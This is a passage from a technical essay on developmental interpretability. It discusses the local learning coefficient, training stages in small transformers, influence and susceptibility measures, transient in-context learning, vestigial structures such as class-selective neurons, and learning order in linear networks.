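Most of the progress measures for grokking require some knowledge of the solution, which researchers rarely have for a language model. Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes only a checkpoint, a loss and some data, so researchers can track it through the training of almost any network. They use it to find stages of training that don't show in the loss curve. It is less clear whether the LLC can help them decide which mechanism formed in a stage.

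### Measuring how fast a region shrinks

Take a network whose weights w* are at a minimum of the loss, so that no small change to them makes the loss lower. Choose a tolerance ε, and consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of this region. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed that as ε gets smaller the volume follows

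V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the LLC. If m is 1, the logarithm drops out.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). The LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The steepness of the loss doesn't affect the LLC, since a loss of 100w² gives an interval of length 0.2ε^(1/2), which has the same exponent as for w².

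With d weights and a loss of w₁² + … + w_d², the region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so an ordinary minimum in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. Neural networks have many such weights, and many combinations of weights that can change together without affecting the loss. This property, called degeneracy, makes the LLC lower than d/2.

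*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) presents the LLC, written λ, as a measure of complexity. λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when a small tolerance on the loss is halved. A network with a low LLC is simple in the sense that a rough description of its weights is enough to stay within the tolerance.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights at random and recording how much the loss rises:

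estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

The chance of sampling a particular setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss at w − (γ/2) × squared distance from w to w*).

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ sets how close the samples stay to the checkpoint. If we ignore γ, the average loss of the samples for a loss of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates match the exponents above.

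Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds a small random change.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose true LLC can be calculated because they only multiply matrices together. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true LLC of an ordinary network, so for an image classifier they only compared estimates with one another. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC, even though most of the networks reached zero training loss.

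### Stages in two small transformers

A theoretical argument suggests that the LLC should change in steps. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.40 and an LLC of 40. A Bayesian learner favors the simpler region A when it has fewer than about 2,300 examples, and moves quite suddenly to B when it has more. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so this argument gives a reason to look for stages but doesn't prove that they exist.

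Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the search on two transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a language model (LM) with about 3 million weights, two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The other had about 50,000 weights and was trained to do linear regression (LR) from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained pairs of x and y, where y was roughly t·x for a hidden t that changed from prompt to prompt, and the model had to predict the next y.

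The researchers estimated the local learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout training and smoothed the resulting curve. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
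| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Began to use position; learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads developed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed; in-context learning score improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best guess that ignores the prompt, which is zero |
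| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Got worse still; many normalisation weights fell to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The regression model's loss hardly changed in LR3 and LR4, while its estimated LLC fell substantially. Someone watching only the loss would have had little reason to suspect that the model was getting worse on large inputs. Standard measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of this model's four stage boundaries. None of the language model's stage boundaries is obvious from the loss.

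The descriptions in the last column came from measurements other than the LLC. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. For LM2, they set the model's position information to zero and found that this began to increase the loss during that stage. For LM4, they used the prefix-matching score from Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. They reported no such finding for LM5 or LR5, and could not describe those stages from the LLC curve alone.

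The stage boundaries also don't mark when a mechanism starts to form. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began writing to and reading from the same internal directions during LM2, before the attention patterns or outputs showed any sign of induction, so dating the circuit from the LM3 boundary would put its start too late. Previous-token attention then rose through both LM3 and LM4.

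In LM3 the LLC fell slightly while part of the induction circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why, though they suggest it may have to do with how the heads interact. The usual Bayesian argument predicts that the loss falls as the LLC rises. A fall in the LLC would also lower the free energy, which combines the two, but there is still no full theoretical account of such stages.

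In five training runs of each model with different random seeds, the first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. In three of the five language-model runs, LM5 split into two stages.

### The LLC of a single attention head

A change in the LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined the measure in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They disturbed only one head's weights, holding the rest fixed, and they measured the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the full training mix. They applied both refinements to the same kind of two-layer language model.

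Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their local learning coefficient (LLC) curves over training, and the groups matched the types they had identified in other ways: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and a remaining group that mostly predicted multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps). They say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final LLC values, so the training history added information. But they already knew the types, mainly from what the heads attend to in the trained model, so here the curves confirmed an existing classification.

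Two induction heads ended training with almost identical LLCs. When Wang and colleagues computed the LLCs using the loss on computer code, one head's was much higher, so they predicted that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablating each head in turn supported this, because that head mattered more for repeated punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues found a new circuit. A two-layer transformer behaves much like a one-layer transformer early in training, and the two start to differ around LM3. They used a trained one-layer model to generate text, then measured each head's LLC on that text. This LLC reflected how much information a head held about the simple multigrams that one layer can predict. In the first layer's multigram heads, it fell relative to the LLC on ordinary text from around LM3. That was odd, because ablation suggested that these heads predicted multigrams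 throughout training.

They proposed that the first-layer heads were giving up some simple multigrams in order to help heads in the second layer with harder ones, such as nested brackets. Three tests supported this:

- At the end of training, ablating one of the first-layer heads damaged the prediction of closing brackets. At step 8,500 it had damaged a different set of multigrams.
- They replaced only the signal that the first-layer heads send to a second-layer bracket head. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the time they had predicted. On brackets that weren't nested, it had little effect by the end of training.
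- During LM4, the second-layer multigram heads read more and more from the directions that the first-layer ones write to.

This supports using training history better than the grouping of heads does, because the developmental curves led the researchers to a mechanism that nobody had proposed. But the evidence for the mechanism comes from the interventions. The test that replaces one signal works just as well on the final checkpoint, so someone who had already thought of the circuit could have tested it there.

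### Which training data matters, and when

Researchers can also use the same sampling to study the training data. Influence functions estimate how much giving one training example more weight would change the model's loss on another, and researchers usually compute them once, for the finished model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) computes them at many checkpoints, using the covariance between the two examples' losses as the weights vary around each checkpoint. If the covariance is positive, giving one example more weight should lower the loss on the other.

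Singular learning theory predicts that influence should peak in a transition. Suppose the weights are in an old phase with probability p and in a new one with probability 1 − p. The switch between phases then adds to the covariance

p(1 − p) × (difference in example i's loss between the phases) × (difference in example j's loss between the phases).

If the losses on two examples are both 4 nats lower in the new phase, the difference between phases contributes 4 to their covariance when the phases are equally likely, but only 0.76 when one has a probability of 95%. The covariance should therefore peak when the phases are equally likely, and the peak should be highest for the examples whose losses differ most between phases.

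Lee and colleagues first confirmed this in a small network that learned a hierarchy of categories. Giving "dog" more weight helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt it later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

To study induction, the researchers retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The influence between repeated tokens from different sequences rose sharply and peaked as induction heads formed, while influence involving the non-repeated tokens barely changed. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so in this case measuring influence did not reveal the change any earlier than the induction scores.

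They then tested whether timing matters. In a 3-million-parameter transformer, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, for 500 steps at a time. Doing this in the first 500 steps, or between steps 1,000 and 1,500, delayed or disrupted induction heads. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference. At steps 4,000 and 5,000, when influence between induction tokens was strengthening quickly, the heads formed much sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about step 7,000. All the runs shared the same starting weights and data order, which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how well the exact windows would carry over to other runs.

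These results are good evidence that influence curves can show when a network is ready to learn something, but they don't help much in choosing between mechanisms. The two induction circuits that Olsson and colleagues described lower the loss on the same repeated tokens, so either would probably produce a peak in influence when it formed.

### Susceptibilities and patterning

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, combined the head-by-head LLC with changes in data. Their measure is the susceptibility of a component, for instance an attention head, to a small shift in the data:

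susceptibility = −covariance of (rise in loss when only the component's weights vary) and (loss on the new data − loss on the ordinary data).

A component's susceptibility measures roughly how fast its LLC changes as the data shifts. The new data can be a single token in one context. If disturbances to a head that raise the general loss also tend to make that token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head was probably helping to predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head was making the token less likely.

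Baker and colleagues calculated this for every head in the two-layer language model on large samples of tokens, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in each of four models trained from different seeds.

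This result is more specific than a stage boundary because it links a particular group of heads to a kind of text. However, the main analysis needs only one checkpoint, so it is a new kind of endpoint evidence, obtained by perturbing weights instead of activations. Baker and colleagues recognised the group as the induction circuit because Wang and colleagues had already identified those heads by other means. The third pattern overlapped less cleanly with known bracket-matching heads and included one head whose role they couldn't explain.

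*Patterning* uses a table of susceptibilities in reverse, to work out changes to the training data. Researchers can apply such a change once, before training, or keep adjusting it during training. The method's success with the induction circuit is good evidence that susceptibilities track how structure really depends on data. Other work in 2026 has applied the tools beyond language and images. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best available. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* applies susceptibilities to models of granular materials.

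### How far the estimates depend on the settings

The estimator has several settings that researchers choose by trial and error. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model. The estimated LLC changed steadily with the logarithm of γ at each of several step sizes. According to the paper, this is consistent with theory because the samples cover more volume when γ is smaller. That may be so, but the LLC as defined doesn't depend on γ.

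We can work out how large the effect is in a simple case. For one weight with a loss of k × w², an exact sampler gives

estimate = nβk / (2nβk + γ).

For the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7 and γ to 100. With these settings, a loss of kw² in a single weight w gives an estimate of 0.15 when k = 1, although the true LLC is 0.5. Lowering γ to 10 raises the estimate to 0.41. Keeping γ at 100 and raising k to 100 gives 0.49. A large γ therefore reduces the contribution of weights on which the loss depends only weakly, and the estimate can rise because the loss has become steeper, even though the true LLC doesn't depend on steepness.

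Setting γ very low doesn't solve the problem. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples have to cover the whole minimum without reaching nearby ones. If they escape to a region of lower loss, the estimate can become negative. The settings also vary between experiments. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 over five experiments to keep the sampling numerically stable. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects to the "ad-hoc localizing term" and to the amount of computation SGLD needs, and proposes a different measure of local volume.

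A more basic problem is that the definition applies only at a minimum, and a network usually isn't at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the estimates were stable throughout training when γ was large enough. They suggest that the estimator might be measuring a different landscape in which the current weights are at a resting point, and leave the explanation as an open problem.

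Their other replies concern the relative values of the estimates. The estimates barely changed with the sampling batch size, or with the dataset size once the dataset was large enough. Switching to a loss that fits the theory more strictly did not change the order of the checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also trust the order of their estimates but not the values. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on linear networks with known LLCs and finds that those with adaptive step sizes do best, which gives researchers a principled way to choose a sampler.

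I think these replies are enough to defend the larger stages. Hoogland and colleagues used one group of settings for each whole run, and the same stages appeared with every seed. When they repeated the estimates for the regression model with different random noise, the standard deviation averaged 4.2, so the drops of 12 and 44 are real changes in the estimate. The rise of 3.6 in LR5 is too small to distinguish from noise. The order of two heads or checkpoints is less certain if their losses differ in steepness, as the simple case shows. In the regression model, curvature fell for part of LR2 while the LLC kept rising, so the estimate doesn't depend on curvature alone. But the curvature measures mostly reflect the steepest directions, and γ distorts what the gentle ones contribute to the estimate.

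The boundaries between stages also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed, how flat it must be to count as level, and whether time is on a logarithmic scale. Once researchers have made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

### Different mechanisms with the same LLC

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC wouldn't identify a mechanism, because two losses can have the same LLC although their weights can vary in quite different ways. For example, w₁²w₂⁴ and (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ both have an LLC of 1/4 at the origin. Near the origin, the weights with low loss form a cross along the two axes for the first loss and a small disc for the second.

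Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates on a network's weights leaves the LLC unchanged. Two minima with different true LLCs therefore can't be the same solution written in different coordinates. Minima with equal LLCs can still differ, as the two induction heads with different specialities illustrate.

In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a stage boundary often has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If two rival circuits for induction both need several parts to form, the LLC should change under either. The boundary is then evidence that something formed, but researchers need the prefix-matching score or an ablation to identify it. A whole curve for each head gives more information than one number. But to identify a mechanism from a curve, researchers would need to know what the curve looks like for each rival, and so far they have matched curves to heads whose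 roles they already knew.

Hoogland and colleagues present the local learning coefficient as a way to detect changes without understanding the mechanism in advance, and add that "it remains to interpret the change". They expect only large changes to produce a boundary between stages, so a mechanism could form without producing one. The method is most useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine.

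### Testing whether the curves can identify a mechanism

The modular addition experiment suggested earlier, in which networks might learn either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, could also test the LLC. Researchers would fix the sampler's settings in advance and estimate the LLC of each component at every checkpoint. They would use half of the networks to learn what the curves look like for each algorithm, then predict the algorithm in the other half before inspecting the final weights. Repeating the analysis with several values of γ would show whether the predictions depend on the sampler. If the predictions were no better than chance, the LLC would still be a way to find training stages, but not to tell these two algorithms apart.

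Testing the labels of the language model's LM3 and LM4 stages requires an intervention. Researchers could train one run with Şahin and colleagues' masking of copyable tokens and a control run with their random masking. If the LM3 and LM4 boundaries disappeared only in the first run, the induction circuit would be a likely cause of them. If the boundaries remained even though no induction heads formed, something else must have been changing at the same time, and the current labels would be wrong or incomplete.

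## Mechanisms that fade and structures left over from early training

An early checkpoint can contain a mechanism that the final network lacks. A structure that forms early in training can disappear, as most of the memorised solution did when a network grokked modular addition. It can also stay in the network but stop affecting the output, which makes it a vestigial structure. Or it can take on a new function, as induction heads seem to do when they turn into function-vector heads. In each case, a researcher who saw the structure form alongside a behaviour and assumed it still produces that behaviour would be wrong about the final network.

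### In-context learning that fades

In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the in-context learning score stayed level after induction heads formed, and researchers tended to assume that the ability lasts. Singh, Chan and colleagues tested this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) by training small transformers for far longer than usual. Each prompt contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a final image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the final image. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from a matching example in the prompt or memorise each character's label.

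Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers used two tests to tell them apart. In one, they relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 at random in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. In the other, the prompt had no example of the character being asked about, which made copying useless.

An earlier study stopped at 500,000 training steps, before accuracy on the copying test reached its peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Copying accuracy peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, and accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. This happened at every network depth they tried, and when they replaced the images with word vectors from a language model. Copying lasted longer when there were more characters to learn, or when some were moderately more common than others. Natural language has both properties,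 which may be why nobody had reported such fading in large language models.

A moderate penalty on large weights stopped copying from fading, at least for as long as the researchers trained the network. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising does. Training without the penalty moved the network from copying to memorised answers, the reverse of the change in modular addition, where weight decay moved the network from memorised answers to a general method.

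The two strategies also seem to compete for space in the network. Models with longer internal vectors kept their copying ability longer, but the extra length didn't consistently help models trained on prompts that only copying could solve, so the benefit probably came from less interference between the strategies. A falling test score doesn't show that the copying circuit is gone, because other parts of the network could be outweighing it.

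### Induction heads with a new job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what happens to the circuit in a smaller model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, and the model had to give the label of one of them.

The strategy that replaced copying was a hybrid of memorisation and reading the prompt. If the right label was missing from the prompt, the final model did little better than chance. If it was present, even next to the wrong character, the model picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. So the model had memorised which label goes with each character, but it needed to see that label in the prompt to output it.

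To find out which strategy controlled the answer at each checkpoint, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25. When asked about X after the swap, a model that copies from the prompt answers 25, and one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. Copying dominated early, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end the model always gave the label from training.

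The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same through this change. When the researchers replaced the second layer of each checkpoint with the final model's second layer, copying still rose and fell on nearly the same schedule. When they instead froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the model's behaviour stayed as it was at that point. The first-layer heads had changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token, which switched the circuit's strategy. Someone who identified the induction heads early in training and found the same heads in the final model could easily have concluded that the model still copied from the prompt.

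It is harder to say whether the final circuit is partly a leftover. The second layer still depends heavily on the first, since removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%. But a one-layer model can learn the hybrid strategy, so the two-layer wiring looks like a leftover from copying.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model's second layer keeps a trace of an earlier copying stage. The researchers trained one model on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. They then froze its second-layer weights in new models and trained those on prompts that only copying could solve. The new models learned to copy when the weights came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training, so wiring of this kind can form without an earlier copying stage. They did not learn to copy with weights from later in that run.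 The normal model's second layer still made copying easy to learn, even when taken from the end of training. That layer may therefore keep a trace of the copying stage, although the difference in training data could also explain the contrast.

Copying emerged in the first place partly because the hybrid strategy needs some of the same parts. Singh and colleagues captured this in a toy model, which in outline has the loss

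(copying error + μ) × hybrid error + α × overlap.

The two errors depend on some shared parameters, which represent the second layer. The overlap term is large when the parameters specific to copying and those specific to the hybrid are both large, so it penalizes keeping both strategies. Suppose each error is 1 when its strategy is absent and 0 when it is perfect, and μ is 0.1. Perfect copying alone then gives a loss of (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1, while a perfect hybrid alone gives (1 + 0.1) × 0 = 0. Copying has fewer parameters to learn, so it forms first, but training ends with the hybrid. If μ is 0, copying alone also reaches a loss of 0, and it persists.

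This suggested that copying would last if it were as accurate as the hybrid. In the original data, the matching example in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical image instead, copying persisted to the end of training. Copying also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, though it fades slowly in models of that size anyway. The test is good evidence for their explanation of why copying fades, since it could have failed.

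### A general solution on the way to a memorised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied how mechanisms fade in a model trained on a regression task like the one in the section on the LLC. Each prompt again contains pairs in which y is roughly t·x, but the hidden t always comes from a fixed list of M values, called tasks. The model can estimate t from the prompt alone, which works for any t, or it can memorise the list and average its values, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better.

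Suppose the list contains only t = 1 and t = 3, and a prompt from some other task has one example, x = 1 and y = 2.2. At the study's noise level, the general method estimates t as 1.96. The memorising method estimates 2.92, because the example fits 3 much better than 1. Memorising gives a lower loss on the listed tasks but can do badly on others.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, varying the number of training tasks, M. With up to 128 tasks, the final models behaved like the memorising method, and with 362 or more they behaved like the general one. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on tasks outside the training set first fell towards the general method's error during training, then rose again.

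They explain this detour by the Bayesian trade-off between loss and LLC described earlier, which shifts as training goes on. A Bayesian learner that has seen n examples keeps the simpler solution until

log n / n < (difference in loss) ÷ (difference in LLC).

If the memorising solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 50, the switch comes at about 55,000 examples, or at about 670,000 if the loss is lower by only 0.001. A longer list of tasks brings the two losses closer together, so the switch should come later, and with enough tasks it may not happen before training ends.

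The estimates mostly fit the theory. The LLC of the memorising models rose with M and passed that of the general solution at about the values of M where the detour began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They took the estimates from final models, so they had no direct estimate for the general solution when a model passed near it. Under the theory, every model should also eventually leave the general solution, but those trained on the most tasks never did, and Carroll and colleagues leave this unresolved.

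In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) dispute the idea that two solutions compete. They studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, so it learns no internal features and can't form circuits. Yet as they gave it more training prompts, it first approximated the general solution and then memorised the tasks. In their analysis, the general solution is roughly the memorising solution with only its simpler terms, polynomials of up to the third degree. A model that learns simple terms first will therefore pass through the general solution on the way to memorising.

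Their main results concern the number of training prompts, not the stages of one run, and a kernel method may not work like a transformer. But they also trained transformers, which took much longer to memorise when they removed the more complex statistical patterns from the set of tasks but kept the number of tasks the same. At the least, the rise and fall of an ability isn't enough to show that one circuit replaced another. In the character task, the evidence for a change of circuit came from swapping layers between checkpoints.

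### Successive circuits for one task

In the cases above, the model lost an ability that the training loss didn't reward enough. In other cases, a new mechanism does the same task better. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, gave a two-layer transformer prompts with four labelled items and one unlabelled item. The examples in each prompt came from one of three tasks, each of which paired items with labels differently. Because the unlabelled item usually didn't appear among the examples, the model had to work out which task they came from.

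The two-layer network's accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own attention pattern. At first both layers attended only to the unlabelled item, and accuracy stayed at 30–40%, about the level of guessing between three tasks. Then the first layer began to attend to the labels in the prompt without matching them to their items, and accuracy reached about 75%. Finally, the first layer joined each item to its label, the second layer read the resulting pairs, and accuracy reached 100%.

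Labels alone help the model by ruling out answers. In a simplified version with two tasks, K items and K labels, the model has memorised two possible answers for each item, one per task. If the wrong task's answer appears in the prompt, it must belong to a different item, so the model can rule it out. With four examples this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model guesses. With 17 items the probability is 25%, so accuracy is 62.5% instead of 50%. The measured accuracies closely matched the researchers' theory. When they used several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly but the attention measures still changed abruptly, so a model's circuit can change without a sudden jump in accuracy.

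A network can replace one mechanism with another that gives the same answers. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment depends on their activity just before, to stay silent for a set delay and then respond. One network first used a region where its activity changed very slowly, which delayed the response. Later in training, its activity ran around a loop that reached the response at the right time. Both mechanisms produce the right output within a trial, but researchers can identify the final one by letting the network keep running afterward. The loop produces the response again, while the earlier mechanism settles into a steady state. Requiring a short silence after the response made networks learn the loop much more often, even though the task looked nearly the same.

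### Neurons that respond to one class

Saphra's usual example of a vestigial structure is a neuron in an image classifier that responds mainly to one class of image. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (average for the favourite class − average for all others) ÷ (average for the favourite class + average for all others).

A neuron whose activation averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Such neurons are easy to interpret, and researchers often presented them as explanations of what a network was doing.

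Ablation soon cast doubt on this. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that selective neurons mattered no more than others in trained classifiers. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, more selective neurons tended to matter less, mostly in the early layers. But removing one neuron at a time can miss a function that several neurons share. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that got the same result when removing single neurons, but found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial when removing many together.

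Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also point out that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded selectivity throughout training. In one network, the penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. These results are strong evidence that selective neurons are largely unnecessary, but only the first network did better with less selectivity.

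It was still unclear why networks learn class-selective neurons. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, over 90 epochs of training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero. They suggest that an untrained network behaves almost linearly, so early layers can pass crude information about classes almost directly to the output.

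Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to those layers. Accuracy fell if the penalty began at the start of training but hardly changed if it began after one epoch or later. Removing selective neurons also did more damage in the early epochs than later, most clearly in two of the three groups of layers. They conclude that the selective neurons in early and middle layers are left over from a period when the network needed them. Biderman and colleagues cite this as a success for studying training.

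The evidence does not fully support that verdict. At every epoch, removing random neurons from these layers did more damage than removing selective ones, so selective neurons were less important than average even at their peak. A weak penalty on selectivity from the start made little difference. When the researchers lifted the strong penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs, so early selectivity probably speeds up learning without being strictly necessary. A strong penalty on an untrained network may also disrupt more than selectivity. Finally, averages over groups of layers do not show that the neurons selective at the end are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch.

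### Telling a vestige from a spare

If removing a structure does little or no damage, the structure may be vestigial, or it may be redundant, like the induction heads described earlier, because other parts can do its job. To tell which, researchers have to remove it together with its likely substitutes. For example, removing structure A might lower accuracy by 1 percentage point and removing B might lower it by 2. If removing both lowers it by 30, each can compensate for the loss of the other. If removing both lowers it by 3, A is not a backup for B, though it could still be a backup for something the researcher hasn't considered.

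Ablating a structure at earlier checkpoints can show whether it once mattered. To test whether it is a leftover, researchers could delete it from a late checkpoint and continue training. If it reappears, training is still producing it, so it isn't just a leftover.

| | Remove it with its substitutes, at the end | Remove it at an early checkpoint | Delete it late and keep training |
|---|---|---|---|
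| Redundant | Much more damage than removing the substitutes alone | Damage, if the substitutes hadn't formed yet | May grow back |
| Vestigial | No extra damage | Damage | Stays away |
| Side effect that never had a use | No extra damage | No damage | May grow back |

Only the first column describes what the structure does in the final network, and it can be filled in without checkpoints. The other two help explain why the structure is there.

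### What tests on the final network could have found

Someone who judges explanations by the final network can therefore find these histories interesting but deny that they were needed, because in these cases careful tests on the final network were enough to correct the wrong explanation. Ablations of trained classifiers had cast doubt on the importance of selective neurons five years before anyone traced those neurons to early training, and Ranadive and colleagues got the same result with their own final networks. Swapping the labels reveals the hybrid strategy without any earlier checkpoint, and running a recurrent network past the end of the trial reveals the loop.

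Training history was more useful for controlling how a model changes with further training. A model from the middle of the character experiments would pass every test for copying, but those tests would not show that copying would disappear with more training. Researchers used an explanation of why it disappears to find a change in the data that made it last. For someone who will keep training a model, this is more useful than correctly identifying the mechanism in one checkpoint.

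### Experiments on inheritance

Researchers could test whether selective neurons are left over from early training by penalising selectivity in the first epoch only and then training normally. If the early and middle layers still ended up as selective as usual, their selectivity couldn't be left over from the early peak. A control run would need an equally strong penalty on responses to arbitrary groups of images. The researchers should also check whether the neurons that are selective at the end of normal training were selective in the first epoch more often than chance would predict.

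In the regression task, researchers could find the parts of the transformer that matter when it is closest to the general solution, then remove the same parts from the final model. If its predictions on the listed tasks became much worse, the memorising solution would seem to build on the general one, as Turnbull and Simon's account suggests. If the predictions barely changed, the memorising solution would more likely be a separate circuit.

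The character task allows a direct test of inheritance. Singh and colleagues found that models that had fully learned the hybrid strategy from data that ruled out copying didn't start to copy when training continued on normal data. After long training on normal data, such a model would use the same strategy as a normal one without ever having had a copying stage. If its second layer made copying easy to learn in a new model, the training data would explain the wiring; otherwise, the normal model's wiring would be partly a product of its history.

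## Learning order as a guide to which mechanism is present

In the character task, the model learned to copy from the prompt before it learned the hybrid strategy, because copying had fewer parts to learn. Many networks similarly learn simpler patterns before more complex ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Learning order might help researchers choose between several explanations that fit the same final network, because a mechanism that training produces easily seems more likely to be present than one it rarely produces. Whether it helps depends on what counts as simple and on whether networks keep what they learn first.

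### Strong patterns before weak ones

Researchers understand learning order best in linear networks, which only multiply matrices. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer changes during training. They started from a table of how strongly each input correlates with each output, and used singular value decomposition to split it into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one robins from canaries.

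Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned. It starts near zero and ends at s. If the starting weights are already lined up with the modes, u changes according to

τ × du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, then slows again as u approaches s. The time to learn half of the mode from a starting value u₀ is

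(τ / 2s) × log((s − u₀) / u₀).

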